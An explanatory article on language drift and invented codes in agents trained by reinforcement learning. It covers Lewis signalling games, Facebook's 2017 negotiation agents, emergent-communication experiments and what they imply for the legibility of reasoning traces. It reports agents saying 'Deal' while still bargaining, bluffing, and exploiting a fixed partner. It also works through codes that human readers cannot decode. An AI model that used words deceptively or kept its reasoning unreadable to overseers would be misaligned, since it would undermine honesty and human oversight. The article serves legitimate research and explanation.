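# Invented codes and language drift in agents trained by reinforcement learning, and what they imply for reasoning traces

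## How reward shapes the messages agents send

Language drift occurs when a model's text moves away from human usage, in form or meaning, while the model trains on a reward. Researchers have studied it mostly in pairs of artificial agents that must exchange messages to finish a task. Some pairs start with no language and develop an invented code, a set of signals whose meanings arose in training or interaction without being taught. Others start with English and lose parts of it, as a pair of negotiation agents at Facebook did in 2017. Language drift matters again because language models now write long passages of reasoning before they answer, and much of their training rewards only the answer.

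In this literature, an agent is a program that observes something and then acts. Its policy is the rule that gives each possible action a probability. A reward is a number the agent receives once the attempt is over. The message channel is the list of symbols the agents may send each other, plus a limit on how many go into one message. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) describes a typical case. One agent sees an object with a colour, a shape and a style. The other has to find out two of these attributes by asking, and it guesses them after two rounds of dialogue. Both agents receive 1 if the guess is right and −10 if it is wrong, regardless of what the messages look like.

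### Copying people and earning reward

In supervised training, a model reads text that people wrote and learns to assign a higher probability to each word the writer used next. For dialogue, Kottur and colleagues describe the usual method as placing the machine in the middle of a conversation between two people and training it to produce what the human said next. The output stays close to human usage because the model is trained to reproduce it. But this training doesn't teach the model to use language for a purpose. A model trained to caption pictures, for example, may describe one correctly but mention only a detail that fits the picture beside it equally well.

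In reinforcement learning the agent produces its own messages and learns from how things turned out. The basic rule is the policy gradient:

∇J = E[ R · ∇ log π(m | s) ]

Here s is what the agent observed, m is the message it sent, π(m | s) is the probability its policy gave to that message, and R is the reward. J is the average reward, E is an average over many attempts, and ∇ is a direction in which to adjust the network's parameters, the numbers that fix its behaviour. The term ∇ log π(m | s) is the adjustment that would make this message more likely in this situation. Training multiplies this adjustment by R, so a message becomes more likely after a positive reward and less likely after a negative one.

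Replacing m with a human's sentence and fixing R at 1 turns the formula into supervised training. So supervised and reward training differ in whose words they use and in what determines whether those words count as good. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook on training language models from people's preferences, draws a related contrast between supervised training, which updates the model word by word, and reward training, which tunes the response as a whole. Rewarding the whole has a side effect in the setup of Kottur and colleagues, where every message in a dialogue gets the same R, so a garbled or pointless message in a winning dialogue becomes more likely along with the useful ones. Over many attempts the useful messages should win out because they appear in winning dialogues more often, but there is no such pressure against a pointless message that does no harm.

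### Lewis's signalling game

The cleanest model of how signals get meanings this way is the signaling game, which the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969. *Reinforcement learning in signaling game* (Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès, 2011) describes how it works. A sender observes a state of the world that the receiver cannot see, and chooses a signal. The receiver sees the signal and chooses an act. Both get a payoff if the act fits the state, and nothing if it doesn't. At the start, no signal has any connection with any state.

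Suppose the state is either a circle or a square, and the signals are "ba" and "ku". *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (Freeborn, 2025) explains the learning with urns. The sender has one urn for circles and one for squares, each holding a "ba" ball and a "ku" ball. The receiver has an urn for each signal, holding a "circle" ball and a "square" ball. Each player draws at random from the urn for the shape or signal it sees, and after a success it adds another ball of the kind it drew to that urn.

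Suppose a circle comes up first, the sender draws "ku", and the receiver draws "circle". Both add a ball for the choice they made. The sender will now answer a circle with "ku" two times in three, and the receiver will answer "ku" with "circle" two times in three. This also affects squares, which have not yet appeared. If the sender answers a square with "ku", the receiver now gets it right only one time in three, but with "ba" the chance is still one in two. Using "ba" for squares will therefore tend to be rewarded more often. One lucky guess has made this code more likely than its opposite, and the same luck with "ba" would have favored the opposite code.

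The game has exactly two perfect codes: either "ku" means circle and "ba" means square, or the reverse. Three objects and three signals allow six, because the first object can take any of three signals, the second either of the remaining two, and the third the last one. With n objects and n signals, there are n factorial perfect codes, or n × (n − 1) × … × 1, which is 3,628,800 for ten objects.

If the ten signals are English words and the ten objects are the things those words normally name, then one of the 3,628,800 codes is the English labelling, and it earns the same reward as each of the others. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, states that if sender and receiver switch the messages around in the same way, their payoffs do not change. Players that begin without any preference are therefore as likely to arrive at English as at any other perfect code, so they almost never do. Barrett (2006),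 in *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game*, ran a three-object game many times and found that every possible pairing of signals with states turned up, which agrees with this symmetry argument.

The reward also doesn't pull a pair of agents towards English once they have settled on another code. Lewis used the game in a theory of convention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention* (2007) summarises his view of a convention as an arbitrary, self-perpetuating solution to a recurring coordination problem. A convention perpetuates itself because nobody gains by being the only one to abandon it. If "ku" means circle to both players and only the sender switches to "ba", the receiver picks the square and both get nothing. They would have to switch together, and they would get no extra reward for doing so.

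Reward does not always produce a good code. The urn learners have been proved to reach a perfect code with two objects, but with more they often get stuck. Barrett found that simulated players failed to reach a perfect code in about 10% of runs with three objects, 22% with four and 59% with eight. In the three-object failures, two signals named the same object and the third stood for both of the others, so the players succeeded two times in three. Hu and colleagues later proved that this kind of learning can end in codes with such synonyms and ambiguities, however long the game goes on.

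Human languages are also compositional: parts of a message stand for parts of its meaning, as in "red" plus "circle". Ordinary reward doesn't directly encourage this either. With sixteen objects, in four colours and four shapes, and messages of two symbols drawn from a list of four, about 21 trillion codes give every object its own message. Only 1,152 of them use one position for colour and the other for shape. Agents using any of the other codes have sixteen unrelated names, and earn the same reward on those sixteen objects. Even a code that looks compositional may not work as one. Freeborn points out that receivers in the standard models learn each combination as a unit, so losing one part of a message also wipes out the information in the other.

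These counts describe only the reward, but the design of the network, the size of the channel and the order of the examples can also make an agent more likely to learn some codes than others. Most importantly, the counts assume that the agents start without preferences.

### Where the agent starts

An agent that has first learned from human text already gives "circle" a high probability when it sees a circle, before it receives any reward. If its partner has learned from the same text, the English code succeeds at once and reward strengthens it. English therefore starts with an advantage that no code has in Lewis's game, but nothing in the reward protects that advantage.

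Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, compared speakers trained in different ways on the same game. A speaker and a listener see the same two pictures, and the speaker sends a message to help the listener pick the target, which only the speaker knows. One speaker learned from scratch through reward, using ten-symbol messages drawn from a set of 100 initially meaningless symbols. When the two pictures looked alike, the listener it had trained with picked the target 98% of the time, but human listeners did so only 50% of the time, which is chance. Another speaker had only learned to imitate human captions, without reward. On the same kind of pairs, its trained listener was right 77% of the time and human listeners 78%.

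The remaining case is an agent that learns first from human text and then from reward, which is how developers now build language models. Strictly speaking, drift can occur only in this case, because an agent that never learned English can't drift from it. *Towards More Human-like AI Communication* (2023), a review of research on agents that develop their own communication, describes language drift as occurring when a supervised language task is combined with reinforcement learning.

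### Three kinds of drift

Lazaridou and colleagues sorted drift into three kinds, building on earlier work that had distinguished the first two. The invented examples that follow illustrate the differences. In each, an agent tells a partner which cup to fetch from a shelf, and the partner fetches the right one.

Structural drift is loss of grammar and fluency. For example, an agent that used to write "the red cup on the left" now writes "red red cup left left". Both people and programs can detect this change. Lazaridou and colleagues measured it by computing how probable a message is under an ordinary language model.

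In semantic drift, a word or sentence keeps its form but comes to mean something else. For example, an agent might write "Take the blue cup" whenever the cup is green. The sentence still reads normally, so an observer can detect the drift only by comparing the message with the actual cup.

Pragmatic drift is harder to detect. For example, an agent might write "There is a cup on the shelf" when it means the left of two cups on a shelf, and "The shelf has a cup on it" when it means the right one. Both sentences are grammatical and true, but the speaker and listener have come to interpret them in a way an outsider would not, so even someone who can see the shelf has to guess which cup is meant. Lazaridou and colleagues therefore measured this drift indirectly, as the gap between the speaker's success with its training partner and its success with people. The measure is rough because people can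 also fail when a message is nonsense, as with the 100-symbol speaker.

The third kind comes from co-adaptation, in which sender and receiver change together, so neither stays tied to an outside convention. If the receiver never learned anything new, the sender could not make "The shelf has a cup on it" mean the right-hand cup, because the receiver would still read it as English.

Training often includes a brake on drift, the KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler), which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another:

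KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(x) log [ P(x) / Q(x) ]

P is the distribution of texts from the model in training, and Q is the distribution from a frozen copy of the model as it was at the start. The sum is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as the trained model favours texts that were improbable under the original. Training then maximises the reward minus β times the KL divergence, where β sets the penalty's strength. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) describes the penalty's purpose as keeping the model from drifting too far from its reference. The penalty depends on the probabilities of texts, not on how a partner interprets them. If the original model would have written "The shelf has a cup on it" one time in ten, and the trained agent now writes it every time the right-hand cup is the target, the divergence in that situation is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits, whether or not the sentence has acquired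 a private meaning.

### From messages to reasoning traces

A reasoning trace, or chain of thought, is the text a language model writes before its answer. *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning* (2025) describes a model that first samples a trace given the question, then samples an answer given both the question and the trace. The trace thus has roughly the same role as the message in Lewis's game, since it comes between the input and the act that earns the reward.

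Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards only the final result. When a program checks the answers, researchers call it reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that dates from autumn 2024. *DAPO* (2025), a widely used open recipe, gives a reward of 1 if the final answer is equivalent to the correct one and −1 otherwise. The policy gradient then applies this number to every word of the trace. A clear argument and a muddled one that reach the same answer get the same reward. *CLIPO* (2026) likewise argues that such feedback is too coarse to separate good intermediate steps from bad ones. *DAPO* also drops the KL penalty for moving away from the starting model, on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length will move far from it anyway.

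People first of all want a reasoning trace to be legible, meaning that an outside reader can follow it. Legibility does not guarantee that the trace reflects the computation that produced the answer, but even a reader who assumes it does can do little with a trace they cannot follow.

The parallel with the two agents looks close so far, but one large difference is that the same model both writes and reads a trace. Most philosophers after Lewis have taken conventions to need a group. Andrei Marmor's reason was that coordination is a problem because each party does not know what the other will do, and a person is not ignorant of his own past behaviour. *Convention for One* (2026) argues against this with everyday examples. Kate sometimes takes her morning pill in the middle of the night and cannot remember afterwards whether she did, so she starts tipping the bottle over as a sign to herself.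 Matthew writes "CER" on his shopping lists for cereal. Each of them plays a signalling game with a later self, and could as easily have used a different signal.

A model that writes a reasoning trace and then conditions its answer on it is writing a message to itself, so it has no separate partner to co-adapt with. It has also learned to read and write from an enormous amount of human text, so ordinary English already works for it. Given these differences, it is unclear whether the invented codes and language drift seen between agents also arise in a single model's written reasoning.

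## The Facebook negotiation agents of 2017

The best-known case of language drift between agents comes from Facebook's AI research lab, where two agents that had learned English from people stopped using it normally while they practised bargaining with each other. The published evidence is only one sentence in a paper and a few lines of dialogue that circulated separately, but newspaper stories about a secret language and an emergency shutdown made the case famous.

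Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017), in *Deal or No Deal?*, were not studying drift. They wanted a program that could negotiate with people in ordinary English, and drift got in the way. (Mike Lewis, the first author, is not the David Lewis of the signalling game.)

### The bargaining game

Two players see the same pool of five to seven objects, which are books, hats and balls. Each player also sees how many points each object is worth to it, but not what the objects are worth to the other player. The whole pool is always worth 10 points to each player. They exchange messages until one marks that they have a deal, and then each separately enters the split it thinks they agreed on. If the entries match, each player scores the value of the objects it received. If they conflict, both score 0. The players may also give up after ten turns, and then both score 0. Some objects are valuable to both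 players, so they can't both score 10.

In one game, an agent bargained with a person over one book, one hat and three balls. The book was worth 6 points to the agent, the hat 4 and the balls nothing. To the person, the book was worth 3, the hat 1 and each ball 2. The agent offered the balls in exchange for the hat and the book. The person refused and asked for the book, leaving the agent everything else. The agent then reworded its demand, and they agreed after the person checked that this meant getting all the balls. The agent scored 10 and the person scored 6. Both would have scored less under the person's proposal, which gave the agent 4 and the person 3.

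Unlike the players in a signalling game, these two agents are rewarded for partly different outcomes. They still need to interpret each other's messages correctly, because they score only if their entries match. They can split that pool of five objects in sixteen ways.

Lewis and colleagues collected 5,808 dialogues between people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The workers reached a deal 80.1% of the time. The agents learned English only from these dialogues, which averaged 6.6 turns of 7.6 words each, or roughly 290,000 words in total.

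### From imitation to self-play

The agent is a recurrent neural network, which reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it. It receives six numbers that give the count and value of each kind of object. In the first stage of training, it learned to predict each next word in the human dialogues and the final split. This supervised agent wrote fluently but gave in too easily. Lewis's slides for an August 2017 Stanford talk, *Deal of No Deal?*, give the example of a partner who writes "I'll take everything" and an agent that answers "Sounds good to me!"

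In the second stage the agent practised against another agent and learned from its score, using the policy gradient. Scores in this game are never negative, so Lewis and colleagues subtracted the average score so far. They also gave more weight to words near the end of the dialogue. The reward for the word at position t was in effect:

Rₜ = γ^(T − t) · (r − μ)

Here r is the agent's score, μ is the running average, T is the length of the dialogue and γ is 0.95. The formula has no term for whether the words are English. If the average so far is 6, a 10-point deal gives the agent's final word a reward of about 4, and a word twenty places earlier about 1.4. With the same average, a failed negotiation gives the final word about −6.

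### The divergence and the two remedies

Only one of the two agents learned during this stage. Lewis and colleagues explain in a single sentence that "updating the parameters of both agents led to divergence from human language". The paper gives no example of the diverged language, no count of odd messages and no figures on how well the agents bargained in it.

Lewis included an example in the Stanford slides. One agent writes "i can i i everything else", followed by a row of full stops. The other replies "balls have zero to me" and then repeats "to me" eight more times. The first agent writes "you i everything else" and another row of full stops. The second replies "balls have a ball to me" and repeats "to me" six more times.

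Co-adaptation would explain how two agents could drift this far from English. As a first remedy, Lewis and colleagues sought to prevent it by training one agent against a fixed copy of the supervised agent, which kept responding to words as it had learned to from the human dialogues.

Freezing the partner doesn't stop every kind of drift. The learner can still add meaningless words that the partner ignores, or find odd phrases that happen to make the partner give in. As a second remedy, Lewis and colleagues therefore trained the learner on the human dialogues as well, making one supervised update on a batch of sixteen examples after every four reinforcement updates. Over 4,086 practice conversations, this comes to about a thousand supervised updates, each pulling the agent's wording back towards human usage whether or not the wording affected its score.

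The Facebook researchers did not test the two remedies separately. He, Chen and colleagues (2018) provide some evidence on the second, the supervised updates, in *Decoupling Strategy and Generation in Negotiation Dialogues*. They ran Facebook's code without those updates and asked people to rate how human their partner's behaviour seemed, from 1 to 5. The supervised agent scored 3.8 and reached a deal in 70% of negotiations, while the agent trained to maximise its own points scored 1.7 and reached a deal in 33%. The latter typically settled on an offer and kept repeating a sentence such as "i need the ball". There was no comparison run with the supervised updates left in, so it's unclear how much of the damage they would have prevented. The repeated sentence is also ordinary English, so the low rating isn't evidence of an invented code.

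### How the constrained agent performed

With both remedies in place, Lewis and colleagues tested the agent against the supervised agent and against people. They also tested a planning method called dialogue rollouts. Before each turn, the agent drafts ten possible messages, runs five simulations of the rest of the conversation for each, and sends the message with the best average result. In the table, the agent's score comes first and its opponent's second, and failed negotiations count as 0.

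| Agent | Points against the supervised agent | Points against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 5.4 to 5.5 | 4.7 to 5.8 | 76.5% |
| Reward-trained | 7.1 to 4.2 | 4.3 to 5.0 | 67.3% |
| Supervised, with planning | 7.3 to 5.1 | 5.2 to 5.4 | 72.1% |
| Reward-trained, with planning | 8.3 to 4.2 | 4.6 to 4.2 | 57.2% |

Reward training helped a lot against the kind of partner the agent had practised with. But against people, the reward-trained agent scored 4.3 points, compared with 4.7 for the supervised agent. It scored slightly more per deal, 6.4 points compared with 6.2, but made fewer deals.

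Lewis and colleagues write that their goal-driven agents tended to rephrase the same demand every turn, which worked better on the supervised agent than on people, who often preferred 0 points to giving in. In one negotiation in Lewis's slides, an agent sends "I will take the balls and hat" four times, while the person asks "Are you reading what I am saying ?" and finally writes "No deal".

This complicates the measure of pragmatic drift that Lazaridou and colleagues later used, which is the gap between an agent's success with its training partner and its success with people. The gap in deals reached was about 11 percentage points for the supervised agent and about 23 for the reward-trained agent. The measure would count the larger gap as pragmatic drift, but if Lewis and colleagues are right, people understood the messages and rejected them.

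Lewis and colleagues also measured how well each agent predicted what people wrote, using perplexity:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ) )

Here p(xₜ) is the probability the agent gave to the next word of a person's message, and N is the number of words. A perplexity of 5 means the agent was, on average, as uncertain as if choosing among five equally likely words. On the test dialogues, perplexity was 5.47 for the supervised agent and 5.86 for the reward-trained one, about 7% higher. So the reward-trained agent had moved a little away from human usage even with both remedies.

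They caution that higher perplexity need not mean worse English, because the agent may have made different strategic decisions about what to say. Suppose people answer a middling offer with "ok deal" six times in ten, and an agent that has learned to hold out gives that reply a probability of only three in ten. Its perplexity rises whenever a person in the test data gives that reply, even if the agent writes its own counter-offers in flawless English. Perplexity here also does not directly measure the quality of the agent's messages, since it is calculated only on words written by people.

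A second measure supports the caution. Lewis and colleagues had each agent rank 2,083 human messages as possible next turns, and recorded the rank of the message the person had actually sent. The average rank was 521.8 for the supervised agent and 517.6 for the reward-trained agent, so on this measure reward training brought the agent slightly closer to people. Adding planning to the supervised agent moved the average to 844.1. Planning doesn't change the network, so the agent had the same English as before but chose different things to say.

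The reward-trained agent with planning had one habit that does look like a change in meaning. It often began a message with "Deal" or "I agree" and then made a counter-offer, which people found frustrating. Lewis and colleagues suggest that it learned this because such words usually come at the end of the human dialogues, and the partner rarely keeps bargaining after them. A simulated partner trained on those dialogues would tend to stop bargaining after "Deal". If so, the agent was using the word for its effect on the partner, without committing to a deal as a person would. This is close to semantic drift, even though the simulated partner did not change.

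In one game, an agent bluffed by asking for four books that were worth nothing to it. It then gave them up as a concession and got both hats, for the full 10 points. This bluff differs from language drift because it works only if the other player takes the request for the books in its ordinary sense.

### The shutdown story

Facebook announced the research in a blog post on 14 June 2017. The post repeated the paper's explanation for freezing the partner, but added that the agents had "developed their own language for negotiating", a phrase that isn't in the paper.

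BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, traced how the story grew from there. On 14 July, Fast Company's design site published an article on whether researchers should stop AI from inventing languages, which included two lines of the strange dialogue. The next day Elon Musk told a conference that AI was a fundamental risk to human civilisation. Between 30 July and 1 August, many outlets reported that Facebook had shut the system down. Quartz quotes one headline as "Facebook engineers panic, pull plug on AI after bots develop their own language".

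Lewis told the fact-checking site Snopes, "There was no panic, and the project hasn't been shut down." The team wanted agents that could talk to people, so it had stopped the experiments in which the agents weren't using English as people do and changed the training. A Facebook spokesperson gave much the same reason in eWEEK's *Facebook AI Experiment Shutdown Holds Lessons for IT Industry*. Dhruv Batra, another researcher on the team, objected that changing the parameters of an experiment is not "unplugging" AI, according to Business Standard's *Media coverage of Facebook AI malfunction irresponsible* (2017).

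The dates support them, because the June paper already described both remedies and the results of agents trained with them. The supposed emergency measure had been public for about six weeks by the time of the headlines. Some of the coverage was also better than its reputation. The Independent ran a shutdown story but noted that the researchers had not panicked. The Register's *Facebook pulls plug on language-inventing chatbots?* (2017) mocked the episode on 1 August, but its explanation, that the researchers had found and fixed a software bug, doesn't match Lewis's. Lewis told Snopes that in the early experiments the team had rewarded the agents only for achieving their goal and not for using good English. By that account, the program worked as written, but the reward left out something the researchers wanted.

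### Was it a language?

The press invented the shutdown, but the story of a secret language came partly from Facebook. Lewis told Snopes that the agents had "in some sense" a simple language, though he called this neither important nor particularly surprising. Batra told Fast Company that agents drift away from understandable language and invent codewords. For example, he said, repeating "the" five times might mean that the speaker wants five copies of an item.

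Quartz took the illustration further in an article meant to calm readers, suggesting that the agents used "iii" to stand for "want" or "orange", although the game had no oranges. Kahn's *In Moltbook hysteria, former top Facebook researcher sees echoes of 2017 panic* (February 2026) also translated "i i can i i i everything else" as "I'll have three, and you have everything else", and described the shorthand as an efficient way of conveying meaning. Neither article gives evidence for its translation. Batra had said in 2017 that there are no "bilingual speakers of AI and human languages", according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Facebook Pulls the Plug as Two AIs Invent Their Own Language*.

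If "efficient" means short, the surviving dialogue is evidence against the claim that the agents' language was efficient. Nextgov's *What an AI's Non-Human Language Actually Looks Like* (2017), a reprint of an article from The Atlantic, has a longer transcript in which most messages are about twenty symbols long, counting the full stops. People playing the game averaged 7.6 words per turn. The reward didn't penalize length, so the agents had no particular reason to be brief. Their messages could still have been efficient in the sense of producing better or faster deals than English did, but Lewis and colleagues published no such comparison.

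It is harder to tell whether the repetitions carried any information. In the longer transcript, one agent's string of "to me" has the same length every time it follows "balls have zero", and a slightly shorter length every time it follows "balls have a ball", so a partner that had read those opening words would learn nothing more by counting the repeats. The other agent's messages are more suggestive because they contain one to five "i"s in a row, which could in principle stand for a quantity. But the counts are somewhat different in the copy in Lewis's slides, so neither version supports a firm conclusion.

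To decode the messages, someone would need many dialogues, with the objects, hidden values and final split for each. They could then check whether the number of "i"s correlated with what the agent wanted or received. A better test would be to delete the repeated words and see whether the partner entered a different split. Lewis and colleagues report neither test.

A Facebook spokesperson told The Atlantic that conversations like this one sometimes still ended in a deal. That isn't much evidence of communication. With sixteen possible splits, two players choosing at random would match one time in sixteen, and two agents that had each settled into a habit could match far more often while ignoring the messages. Evidence of communication would be that the agents agreed more often with their own messages than with scrambled ones.

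The repetitions may simply be loops. A network that chooses each word from the words before it can get stuck, since one "to me" makes another more likely. Lewis and colleagues also used a sampling setting that favors likely words more strongly, so that a word twice as likely as another became four times as likely. If a loop didn't lower the score, reward training would have created little pressure to remove it. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *balls have zero to me to me to me to me* (2017), found the dialogue strikingly similar to what Google Translate produced when people fed it nonsense. Asked whether it was like a new kind of human language, Liberman answered "probably not", but added that there wasn't enough information to tell.

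A code was plausible, because other agents had already developed them. Ryan Lowe, then a research intern at OpenAI, told The Register that this was "a very general phenomenon" and that agents with simple tasks often do better with something like Morse code. His remarks don't show that Facebook's agents had a code. The case does show, by the researchers' account, that two agents that began with English moved away from it when both learned from reward alone.

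### The same game with a larger model

In *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games*, Liao, Tomlin and Klein (2024) used the same game of dividing books, hats and balls to train GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model that had already learned from far more text than the 5,808 dialogues used in 2017. Two copies of the model played 500 games per round. Liao and colleagues kept the dialogues with above-average scores, trained the model to reproduce them, and repeated this for up to ten rounds. Both players therefore changed together, and in the main experiments the model was given no human negotiations. The 2017 agents had drifted away from English under roughly the same conditions.

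This time the agents remained usable. Under the original scoring, the model's average score against people rose from 0.8 to 4.9, and the share of games with people that ended in a deal rose from 13.3% to 76.5%. Most of the improvement came from reaching valid deals at all, because the untrained model often broke the rules or made up objects. Training did make the model's dialogues shorter and its vocabulary smaller. When Liao and colleagues instead gave both players their combined score, the dialogues grew longer. Results with people then peaked at 11.6 points and began to decline before the tenth round.

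Liao and colleagues suggest that their result may have differed from the earlier one because ten rounds were too few for the model to become overadapted to itself, or because better language models resist the harmful effects of self-play. Their training rule also differed, as it only copied successful dialogues and never made the words of failed ones less likely. The experiment changed all of these things at once, so it can't show which kept the agents speaking English.

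## Codes invented from nothing

The Facebook agents had learned English first, so a few lines of dialogue couldn't show whether they had replaced it with a code or only become worse at using it. Agents that start without any language are an easier case. If one agent consistently picks the object another is referring to, and can identify it only from the other's messages, those messages must carry that information. Foerster and colleagues showed in *Learning to Communicate with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2016) that neural networks could develop such signals without a programmer writing the protocol. Other groups soon began to study what the signals meant.

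### A game about pictures

Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, had two networks play the signalling game with photographs of 463 kinds of thing, such as cats, apples and cars. In each round both agents saw the same two pictures, but only the sender knew which was the target. It sent one symbol from a list of 10 or 100. The agents received the pictures through a network already trained to classify photographs, so they didn't start entirely blank.

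After training, the agents succeeded in 99% to 100% of rounds. One type of sender used as many as 58 of its 100 symbols. Another type used only two, and its receiver still found the target 99% of the time.

Lazaridou and colleagues noticed that the two symbols roughly separated living things from non-living ones, but that distinction can't fully explain how two symbols were enough for 463 kinds of thing. If the symbols meant only "living" and "non-living", the receiver would have to guess whenever both pictures fell in the same class. At most about half of all pairs mix the two classes, so this code would succeed at most about 75% of the time.

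The agents would do better with a code that compares the two pictures. Suppose both agents can work out the brightness of each picture. The sender uses "ku" when the target is the brighter picture and "ba" when it is the darker one. This code needs only two symbols and works for almost any pair, but neither symbol names what a picture shows, such as a cat.

Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, found strong evidence that agents in this game do compare the two inputs. They repeated the experiment with the type of sender that uses many symbols, then gave the trained agents random numbers in place of the numbers that describe a picture. The agents still found the target 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers swapped which input was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of pairs.

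One version of the 2016 experiments was meant to encourage more general meanings. The two agents saw different pictures of the same kinds of thing, for example a Chihuahua for the sender and a Boston terrier for the receiver. Bouchacourt and Baroni found that agents trained this way also succeeded on noise, 87% of the time. Agents trained on identical pictures scored only 72% when tested on different pictures of the same things, which was worse than they did on noise. If a symbol had meant "dog", they should have done better on the different pictures than on noise.

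They also measured how similar each agent's internal representations were for every pair of pictures, and compared these similarities across agents. The correlation between sender and receiver was 0.98, while the correlation between either agent and the original picture descriptions was 0.33. In the sender, the similarity between two photographs of avocados fell from 0.82 to −0.27, while the similarity between a cabin in a field and a telephone rose from 0.02 to 0.94. The two agents' representations had moved towards each other and away from the categories people use. The agents had therefore co-adapted, even though they didn't start with English.

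A partial match between symbols and human categories, as in the 2016 experiments, is weak evidence that the symbols have human-like meanings. Things in the same category tend to look alike, so a code for low-level visual details will also match the categories to some extent.

Lazaridou and colleagues also tried to make their code readable. The sender alternated between playing the game and learning to label pictures with 100 ordinary names, using one symbol per name. The agents still communicated perfectly. People who saw the sender's word and a pair of pictures picked the target 68% of the time. Most of these pictures showed things that weren't among the 100 names, so the sender had to use the names it had for other things. It used "dolphin" for a piece of sea, and all ten people who rated that pair chose correctly.

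### Agents in a simulated plane

In *Emergence of Grounded Compositional Language in Multi-Agent Populations* (Mordatch and Abbeel, 2017), agents developed something closer to phrases. They moved around a flat simulated world with coloured landmarks. Each agent had a private goal that could involve another agent, such as getting the blue agent to go to the red landmark, and all the agents shared the reward. In the main experiments the agents couldn't see each other, and each had its own orientation, so they couldn't just send coordinates. At every step an agent could send one of 20 symbols or stay silent.

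The agents developed separate symbols for actions, for landmark colours and, in groups of three, for individual agents. The researchers later gave these symbols English labels, so that one agent's messages read "GOTO, GREEN" and another's "RED-AGENT, GREEN, LOOKAT". With two agents, the "go to" symbol usually came first, because the listener could start moving towards the middle of the landmarks before it learned which one to visit. When there was only one landmark, the agents developed no symbol for it.

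The reward for finishing the task did not produce this by itself. Mordatch and Abbeel added a second reward that favoured symbols already in wide use. If the agents have sent n symbols so far, and nₖ of them were symbol k, then sending k again earns:

log [ nₖ / (α + n − 1) ]

Here α is a constant. In practice the result is negative, so it acts as a penalty, which is smaller for common symbols. The penalty for a symbol the agents have used 300 times is about 3.4 smaller than for one they have used 10 times. This encourages them to reuse symbols. Three agents, two actions and three landmarks form 18 combinations. A vocabulary of 20 symbols is large enough to give each combination its own symbol, but a compositional code needs only eight symbols, one for each agent, action and landmark.

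A strict limit on the number of symbols worked less well, because the agents gave one symbol several meanings and got stuck. With 20 symbols and the penalty, they used many at first and then settled on fewer. The agents also received a bonus for predicting one another's goals. The whole simulation was differentiable, so the training method could calculate directly how a change in a message would affect the outcome, instead of using the policy gradient. The experiment shows that agents can reach a word-like code with this much help, but not that ordinary reward leads to one.

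### Task and Talk

Kottur and colleagues tested how much limits on the channel affect the form of the code. In their game, Task and Talk, a questioner had to find out two attributes of an object that only the answerer could see. The 64 objects varied in colour, shape and style, with four options for each, and each agent sent one symbol in each of two rounds. The agents trained on 80% of the objects and were tested on the other 20%.

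They ran the game in three settings. In all three, the agents got every training object right.

| Question symbols | Answer symbols | Answerer's memory | New objects: both attributes right | New objects: at least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 | Kept | 25.6% | 79.5% |
| 3 | 12 | Kept | 38.5% | 88.4% |
| 3 | 4 | Wiped between rounds | 74.4% | 94.9% |

Random guessing would get both attributes right about 6% of the time. The test had only 78 cases, from 13 new objects with six possible tasks each, and the percentages for getting both right match 20, 30 and 58 correct answers.

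When each agent had 64 symbols, the answerer mostly ignored the questions. It used its two turns to identify the whole object, and the questioner picked out the attributes it needed. Symbol 14 followed by 31 meant a filled red triangle, and so did 40 followed by 1. The agents had in effect memorised a codebook that had no entries for new objects.

Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabulary to three question symbols, enough for one per attribute, and twelve answer symbols, enough for one per value. Instead, the questioner's first symbol stood for a pair of attributes, such as Y for colour and shape in either order, and its second symbol had no consistent use. The answerer used its two symbols together to pick out one of the 16 possible pairs of values, so its second symbol had no meaning without the first.

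A smaller, invented code of this kind shows how well it can defeat a reader. Suppose there are three colours and three shapes, and the answerer sends two symbols, each of them 1, 2 or 3:

| | Second symbol 1 | Second symbol 2 | Second symbol 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **First symbol 1** | red circle | blue square | green star |
| **First symbol 2** | blue star | green circle | red square |
| **First symbol 3** | green square | red star | blue circle |

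A partner that has learned this table earns the full reward every time, but no single symbol means "red". The three red objects are 1 1, 2 3 and 3 2, so every symbol occurs with red exactly once in each position. The same is true of every other colour and every shape. A person trying to decode the messages would probably start by counting which symbols go with which colours, and would find no pattern, however many dialogues they had. For the same reason, checking whether the number of "i"s in the Facebook dialogue tracked what an agent wanted could miss a code that depended on combinations.

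The person would have to look at both symbols together and memorise nine entries. Knowing the messages for "red circle" and "blue star" would not help with "red star", as it would if one position stood for colour and the other for shape. The agents in the second setting had to distinguish 16 pairs of values for each of three pairs of attributes, or 48 entries in total. They had 144 possible answers for each set of 16, so many answers could be synonyms.

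In the third setting, Kottur and colleagues cut the answerer's vocabulary to four symbols, to leave less room for synonyms, and wiped its memory between rounds, so that a symbol couldn't mean one thing in the first round and another in the second. The questioner now used X to ask for colour, Y for shape and Z for style. For a filled red square, the answerer replied to Y with 2, meaning "square", and to X with 4, meaning "red". The meaning of an answer symbol depended only on the question it followed, so a person could learn the whole code from twelve entries.

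Arithmetic explains why these limits work. Two answers with four possible symbols each give 16 combinations, which is just enough to identify, for example, every combination of colour and shape. Without memory, the reply to X can depend only on the object. And with three question symbols for three pairs of attributes, each symbol has to help with two of the pairs. Suppose X helps with colour and shape, and also with colour and style. The reply to X can't include anything about shape, because identifying colour and style takes all 16 combinations, and it can't include anything about style, because identifying colour and shape does too. The reply can therefore describe only colour.

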